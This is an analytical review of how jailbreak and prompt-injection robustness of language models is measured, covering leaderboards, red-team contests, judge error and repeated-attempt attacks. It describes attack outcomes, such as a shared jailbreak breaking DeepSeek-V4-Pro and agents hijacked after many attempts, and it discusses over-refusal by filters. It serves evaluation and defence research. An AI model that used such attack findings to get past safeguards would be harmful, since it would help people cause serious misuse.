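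The argument for a minimum standard is strongest when a model fails it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against combinations of widely available techniques that two competitors resisted, so it's hard to claim that better protection was technically infeasible. A pass is much less informative, and FAR.AI says it wouldn't show that a model is secure. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks because each one needs its own search against the model, which would have been too expensive across so many attacks and requests. But adaptive attacks got past nearly all the defences Nasr and colleagues examined.

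The threshold for calling an attack universal is also generous to developers, since an attack that worked on 70% of requests about explosives would not count but would still be very useful to a bomb-maker. Developers could also train on the test, as with any fixed list, though FAR.AI made this harder by withholding some attacks and removing operational details from the published report.

An update can raise or lower the number of jailbreaks found. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the ten universal jailbreaks in biology disappeared, but FAR.AI found as many as before or more in the other four domains. By December 2026 all four companies had released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7. FAR.AI plans to test new flagship models as they come out. Until it tests these, the July figures are poor evidence about the models people now use.

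### DeepSeek-V4-Pro's perfect score on plain requests

The largest difference between plain and disguised requests comes from an earlier FAR.AI test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine reported the results in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026). They asked the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but three kinds of attack succeeded 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time. No domain had a success rate below 98%.

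These attacks didn't take much skill or time. The slowest took about two and a half hours and the quickest about 15 minutes. The quickest was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it could still help the attackers.

Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of requests or explain how they judged the replies, but the jump from zero to almost 100% is so large that these details probably wouldn't change the conclusion. FAR.AI later used the same weakness, drafting the harmful requests for its leaderboard with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

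The team attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add filters, but it can't add them to copies people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues point out that a shared jailbreak will keep working on those copies indefinitely. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and in Scale AI's September exercise the leading open-weight model also did far worse than the closed models.

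### Gray Swan's private test items

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public collection of 17 benchmarks, but Gray Swan keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of developers' training data. Two of the benchmarks measure how well guardrails hold when attackers want help with chemical or biological weapons, in both single messages and longer conversations. The published figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

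| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but as a rough guide, if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's protection on biological weapons after about 24 attempts. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan found that protection against chemical and biological misuse weakens under sustained pressure.

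Golchin and Wetter could count the duplicates and alarming words in AdvBench because anyone can download it. Gray Swan keeps its items secret, so outsiders cannot check them in the same way. Secret items can also leak, because testing a model through a company's service means sending the company the prompts. Gray Swan will therefore need to write new items regularly to keep the scores meaningful.

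### Prize contests with anonymous models

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests on a website called the Arena. Since September 2024 it has run 19 contests covering 147 models and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. Models appear under code names, and the rules of one contest, *machine in the middle*, forbid contestants from trying to identify them. The code names keep contestants' opinions of a company from affecting which models they attack. They also let developers enter unreleased models, but the public may never learn what those models were. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* for a 2025 contest still lists some entries under names such as "Model Pollux".

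The models have become harder to break. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that participants in the first contest often broke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled participants could usually break those too within about a day.

In Hazard Hunt, a November 2026 contest in which the models faced the same pool of participants, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

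The tracker also shows that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got 157,308 successes, or 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded. These totals appear without a heading directly under the entry for Hazard Hunt, and they almost certainly describe that contest. They can't cover all 19 contests, because they include only 26 models. Hazard Hunt's entry lists 24 models, and Gray Swan doesn't explain the difference.

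### Why 2.8% is a misleading average

The 2.8% is an overall rate, and the odds of success differed widely between contestants. On average, each person sent about 1,260 messages. If every message had a 2.8% chance of success, whoever sent it, even someone who stopped after 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In fact, 74% of the contestants never succeeded, while the rest averaged 133 successes each.

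Both persistence and skill could produce this pattern. Many people probably sent a few messages and gave up, while a small group kept going for days. Some contestants must also have known or learned better techniques, and someone who finds an attack that works can try it on other models and tasks. The totals alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

FAR.AI's test shows the effect of skill more clearly, since its random and expert attacks drew on the same 67 techniques. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. Against Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. The expert's knowledge of which techniques to combine therefore made a universal jailbreak 12 to 26 times as likely. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so a determined specialist could probably do better.

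For a developer worried about serious misuse, the average success rate in a public contest is a poor guide, because the failed guesses of several thousand beginners lower it without making the model any safer from skilled attackers. Beginners can also copy the experts' attacks. In a month-long contest in spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, of which about 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark that the organisers built from this data, with an attack success rate close to 100% on every agent they tested. The same models therefore look fairly robust or almost defenceless, depending on whether the test uses everyone's attempts or a selection of good ones.

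Rates from different contests are hard to compare, partly because the unit varies. In one contest with eight models, Gray Swan counted 4,389 successes among 64,844 submissions, a rate of 6.8%. The models wrote 606,345 replies during that contest, so the rate per reply was 0.7%. The contest also counted an attack only if it worked on several test cases. The 2.8% from November is a rate per message, so most or all of the difference between it and the 6.8% could come from how successes were counted rather than from models becoming safer.

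The pool of attackers changes too. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than tricking a chatbot. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If the best attackers leave, success rates will fall even if the models stay the same.

Large contests with specialised attacks usually produce at least one failure. In one contest on indirect prompt injection, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

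A contest can't show how often people misuse a model in real life, because the contestants have permission, hope to win money and don't have to fear arrest.

### Over-refusal as a counterweight

FAR.AI's leaderboard contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. In the test of Claude Fable 5, a filter in Anthropic's service blocked all 360 plain requests before the model began to answer. The filter may be very accurate, or it may also block a lot of harmless science, and FAR.AI's test can't distinguish the two.

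Paired prompts like those in JailbreakBench can check whether a model refuses harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts, some that sound dangerous but are harmless and others that look similar but are unsafe. The lab now marks the set as saturated.

*FORTRESS* (2025) applies the same idea to disguised requests about national security and public safety. Experts wrote 500 adversarial prompts for its public set and paired each with a harmless one. For each adversarial prompt, they also wrote four to seven questions that a judge uses to decide whether the reply is harmful. These questions give the judge more specific guidance than a general instruction to look for danger.

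On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five tests:

- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis developed to see whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques

The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The first share gets more weight because the harms are severe. If it counts twice as much as the second, a model that refuses everything scores only 67 out of 100.

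A single combined score doesn't show how well a model does on harmful and harmless requests separately. With the same weights, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 96% of harmless ones would score 92, as would one that refuses 99% and answers 78%. A hospital and a children's app might reasonably want different models, but neither could choose between these two from the combined score. The index also mixes ordinary and adversarial tests, so anyone worried about jailbreaks needs the separate AA-Safety-Adversarial score.

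The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or the sexual abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. That makes the scores easier to defend, but the hardest decisions about over-refusal often arise in those borderline cases.

Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' services and ran open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. It wanted to simulate a motivated attacker, and the comparison is fair for that purpose because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. It is less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters, since the finished product could be considerably safer than the model's score suggests. The ranking also doesn't separate the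 effect of a closed model's training from that of the filters around it.

### Who pays the testers

The three organisations are independent in that they don't make the leading models, but they have ties to companies that do. FAR.AI, a non-profit, says on its *model evaluation* page that its testing before and after release has helped various developers improve their guardrails, and that it also works for governments.

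Gray Swan has closer ties to AI developers. Kahn reports that it tests unreleased models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for its autumn 2026 contest on prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale*, a sales page, advertises the Arena as a way for developers to test models before launch. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, Faisal reports, but it sells private tests to the same industry. It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, though Nvidia's model finished last in Hazard Hunt.

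Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of AI risks it had developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. Its other partners include Cisco and Scale AI, which sell security products or testing, and Gray Swan. These partners helped identify which harms the index should cover first. Several build models, so they have an interest in what the index measures, even if none of them influenced a score.

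Outsiders have some ways to check the work. Gray Swan publishes its scores for anyone to download, but not the test items. FAR.AI offers its unredacted report, which shows the successful attacks, to governments, AI developers and established security researchers.

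## How reliable attack success rates are

Red-teaming can make a model look more dangerous than it is, just as fixed benchmarks can make it look safer. The attack success rate rises when a judge labels harmless replies as harmful or when researchers count successes generously. The MLCommons judge, for example, wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe replies to jailbreaks. Either problem could widen the gap between results on plain requests and attacks without any change in the model.

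### Few papers define harm

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 academic papers on red-teaming language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what was harmful. Fourteen papers used a text search that counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", though some of them also used other judges.

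A text search can't distinguish a dangerous reply from a silly one. Suppose a model is asked for fake news and writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it isn't true. The search counts the attack as a success because the model didn't refuse, though a person might reasonably decide that the headline would fool nobody.

The review covers papers from major academic venues up to June 2025, so its counts don't describe companies' system cards or more recent work.

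### Eight judges on the same replies

Wan and colleagues ran an automated attack on two open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using all 520 AdvBench prompts, and had eight judges each score the same 1,040 replies. The first author also labelled every reply without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 successful attacks.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed, of 48 | False alarms |
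|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
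| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, so the whole spread from 1.9% to 7.7% came from the other 112.

A judge can also get the right rate because its errors cancel out. GPT-4o with a 1–5 scale flagged 48 replies, as many as the human did, but 16 of them were false alarms and it missed 16 real successes. Its rate also depended on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some researchers do, gave 1.3%.

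Two judges disagreed about whether Llama 2 or Llama 3 was easier to attack. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher attack success rate, largely because it missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation gave Llama 3 the higher rate, but 32 of the Llama 3 replies it flagged were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Only the Moderation result remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The human labels showed little difference between the models, and the other six judges put them within a point of each other.

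One person supplied all the human labels, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have disagreed. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than as the truth. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, and replies from current models may be easier or harder to judge.

The judges also scored a second attack, which altered the models' internal signals to suppress refusals. Its measured success rate ranged from 65.8% to 97.1% depending on the judge, but every judge rated it far more successful than the first. The choice of judge can change which of two attacks ranks higher when their success rates are close, but it didn't in this experiment, where the gap was large.

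### When judges do little better than guessing

The most pessimistic evidence about judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026). The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, using four kinds of attack and repeated plain requests. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

The team then tested four automated judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the cutoff didn't help much, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

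*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives three reasons why judges that did well in their developers' tests do badly here. Attacks can make a model produce garbled or oddly worded text, unlike the replies the judge learned from. Each model also has its own style. Finally, some topics are harder to judge than others, as propaganda is subtler than explicit violence.

The more replies an attack collects, the more chances the judge has to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. The team corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved that attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

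In these results, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals, the easiest replies to judge. An accuracy near 50% therefore describes how well judges sort difficult cases, not how often they are wrong across a whole test. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier disagreed with the human on only 2.6% of all replies, but on at least 18% of the 112 replies on which the judges disagreed.

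The correction can only lower a success rate, because nobody checked the unflagged replies for harmful ones. The judges in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* missed successful jailbreaks far more often than they flagged safe replies, so correcting both kinds of error there could well raise the success rates.

It is also unclear how often the first judge's flags were wrong. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts give. If the counts are right, people agreed with only about one in five of the judge's flags. The paper's remark that higher ratings were rarer supports this reading.

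Other judges have done much better on other sets of replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each one. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other, and flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. The HarmBench classifier, which did so badly in the other study, matched the human labels on 88.3% of replies in the first set.

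Easy refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Mu's second set contained none. But only 73 of its 330 replies were successful attacks, so a judge that labeled every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right on 85.5% of this set, but more than a third of the replies it flagged as successful attacks were not. JADES may also have had an advantage on the first set, because its developers built it.

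A judge's accuracy on one collection of replies is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another. Some red teams use several judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies rate the reply as harmful. The team had previously used three judges, but one confirmed 99–100% of the flagged replies, so its vote added almost nothing. A strict vote removes many false alarms but also discards some real successes. It also can't catch mistakes that the judges share, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* the judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong.

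### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming studies often compare attack success rates that measure different things. This is like comparing the two-year survival rate for a new drug in one medical trial with the three-year survival rate for an old drug in another. A higher percentage for the new drug wouldn't show that it was better.

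An attack success rate estimates the chance that a certain kind of request will get a model to produce a certain kind of harmful output under stated conditions. Two rates are comparable if they accurately estimate the same thing. Both studies must therefore give the attacker the same goal and resources, use the same requests to represent that goal, and count the same number of attempts as one trial. Their judges must also apply the same standard equally well.

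Using the same prompts doesn't help if the prompts are poor examples of harm, because a high success rate on them is little evidence about safety. One large jailbreak study included a request for tips on using adult dating apps among its "harmful" prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

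Using the same judge isn't enough either. If α is the true success rate, *h* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = h × α + f × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both give harmful replies to half of all requests, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of harmful replies and 16% of safe ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of safe ones, so the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, because the true rate is 50% for both models.

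Something similar may have happened with two older Claude models in a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. The attack success rate was 24% for Haiku and 40% for Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

### One attempt or many

How successes are counted can change the reported rate even more. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time and a rival attack 31%. They counted their own attack as successful if any of 392 replies to a request succeeded, but allowed the rival only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

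Suppose two laboratories send the same 100 requests to one model. Forty of the requests have a 5% chance of getting a harmful reply each time they are sent, and the other 60 never get one. The first laboratory collects one reply per request. The second collects 50 and counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of them. These are the attack success rates they should expect, first with a perfect judge and then with one that wrongly flags one safe reply in 200.

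| Judge | One reply per request | Any of 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 2.0% | 36.9% |
| Flags 0.5% of safe replies | 2.5% | 50.9% |

The model is the same in both columns, but the judge's errors add half a point to the first laboratory's result and 14 points to the second's.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect with real replies. They sent 160 prompts from a published jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, took 50 replies to each, and got a success rate of 83%. The published rate for one plain attempt was 31%, and the best jailbreak in that study reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a very high randomness setting, which tends to produce strange text, and their judge's developers had seen it flag replies containing no words. Even so, part of a jailbreak's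 apparent effect may come from making many attempts.

Llama 2 would be no safer if repeating a plain request worked nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. The one-attempt benchmark would have overstated the model's safety, and an attacker would need less skill than the jailbreak study suggests.

Repeated attempts can make indirect prompt injection against agents much more likely to succeed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tried five malicious tasks on an agent running an older Claude model. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. VentureBeat reports that the success rate against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th when the agent controlled a graphical interface without extra safeguards. In a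 restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack failed all 200 times.

One-attempt and many-attempt success rates are not interchangeable, because the first applies to someone who asks once and the second to a persistent attacker. Even the ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts are counted. Feng and colleagues found that one attack had overtaken another by the fifteenth attempt.

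### Noise from prompts and software

Success rates can also vary for reasons unrelated to the judge. The first that Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) discuss in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* is the small number of prompts. Public test sets usually contain 100 to 500, and some papers use as few as 40 of them. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and that range doesn't account for real attackers sending different kinds of requests.

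Small software choices can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate varied from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system prompt. In a test on Llama 2, a programming mistake in handling a single space character cut the success rate from 91% to 63%, making the model look safer than it was.

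Other common practices also make a model seem safer than it is. Many researchers record only the model's most predictable reply, so they miss the kind of failure that Angell and colleagues found by repeating each question. Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its answer with a set phrase, so a model that normally begins differently can seem more robust than it is. Unequal attack budgets can bias a comparison in either direction.

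Beyer and colleagues also compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by up to 25 percentage points across attacks and up to 24 across models. At least one judge must therefore have been stricter on some attacks and models than on others.

Errors by an automated judge can change the conclusion of a model comparison. OpenAI compared its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, and Beyer and colleagues estimated the results from a chart. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. When people checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and a gap that large would arise by chance 38% of the time. The judge had raised Claude's failure rate from 10% to 21%,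 but o1's only from 8% to 12.5%. Beyer and colleagues said OpenAI's broader conclusion still held because the company had also used larger internal test sets.

Tolerating some of this noise may be reasonable. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets let researchers with little money try ideas quickly, and that 50 prompts are enough to demonstrate a very large effect. Research on image generation advanced rapidly despite flawed measures. But a test that can show that an attack works may be much too noisy to rank two models whose scores are a few points apart.

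### Compliance and real harm

Even a perfect count of compliant replies could overstate the danger, because a model can comply without giving useful help. In one reply collected by Wan and colleagues, the model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. A judge that checks only for refusals would count that reply as a successful attack.

Human labels can settle whether an attack succeeded only if the annotators know what counts as success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, annotators counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. For weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues also counted steps towards the goal that wouldn't fully work, but they required fake news to be capable of causing harm. Their annotator sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false, and might have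 accepted a fabrication as plausible.

Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%.

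Developers can't count on jailbreaks to make a strong model useless, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this in safety arguments. However, answering multiple-choice questions is very different from giving practical help with a weapon. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its performance on average.

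Successful attacks also differ in how much damage they would do. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program on the user's computer. The 57% average weights them equally, although a company would worry far more about the second.

### What judge errors can't explain

Judge errors don't always exaggerate the gap between plain requests and attacks. If the judge has the same error rates on both sets of replies, the formula for the measured rate gives

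measured gap = (h − f) × true gap

A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and flags 10% of safe ones would shrink a true gap of 40 points between the two sets to a measured gap of 32. Judging errors enlarge the measured gap only if the judge's error rates differ between the sets, as the MLCommons judge's did.

The same formula gives a minimum for the true success rate when researchers collect one reply per request. Even if the judge catches every harmful reply,

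true rate ≥ (measured rate − f) / (1 − f)

The reworded requests in Golchin and Wetter's experiment had a measured success rate of 87.5% on AdvBench. If their judge had flagged safe replies as often as the MLCommons judge did, the true rate would still be at least 82%. But a judge that flags 5% of safe replies could produce a measured rate of 5% for a model that never does anything harmful. Judge error can therefore explain low success rates and small differences much more easily than high rates and large differences. Calculating the minimum true rate requires an accurate estimate of how often the judge flags safe replies, and that estimate has to come from replies to the attack in question.

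A single failure shows that a model can fail in that way, regardless of these rates, if other testers can reproduce it and an expert confirms that the reply would help someone cause harm, as Kaur also argues. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this use of red-teaming from their criticism, because a tester who is looking for examples of failure isn't trying to measure how common they are. The developer can start fixing the failure without knowing the rate. But one failure doesn't show which of two models is safer, or how much effort an ordinary attacker would need.

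### What a study should report

Kaur's template for clean results asks for the number of trials and failures. Studies that report successful attacks need to give those too, along with enough detail for readers to tell what the rate measures:

- what counts as a success, and whether the model only has to comply or has to give help that could cause harm
- the requests, and how the researchers chose them
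- the model version, its settings and system prompt, and any active filters
- the attacker's budget, the number of replies per request, and how many of them had to succeed
- the success rate of plain requests with the same number of replies
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff
- the judge's error rates against human labels, separately for each model and attack
- the margin of error

Wan and colleagues also suggest scoring the replies with more than one judge to see whether the conclusion changes. This takes few resources compared with running the attacks.

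Human checks are more expensive, but Beyer and colleagues consider about 100 replies manageable for each new attack or defence. A sample that size would expose a judge that is wrong half the time, but it can't measure a small error rate precisely. If people reject 10 of 100 flagged replies, the true share of false alarms among flagged replies could be from about 5% to 18%. The sample should also include unflagged replies, since any harmful replies the judge missed will be among them.
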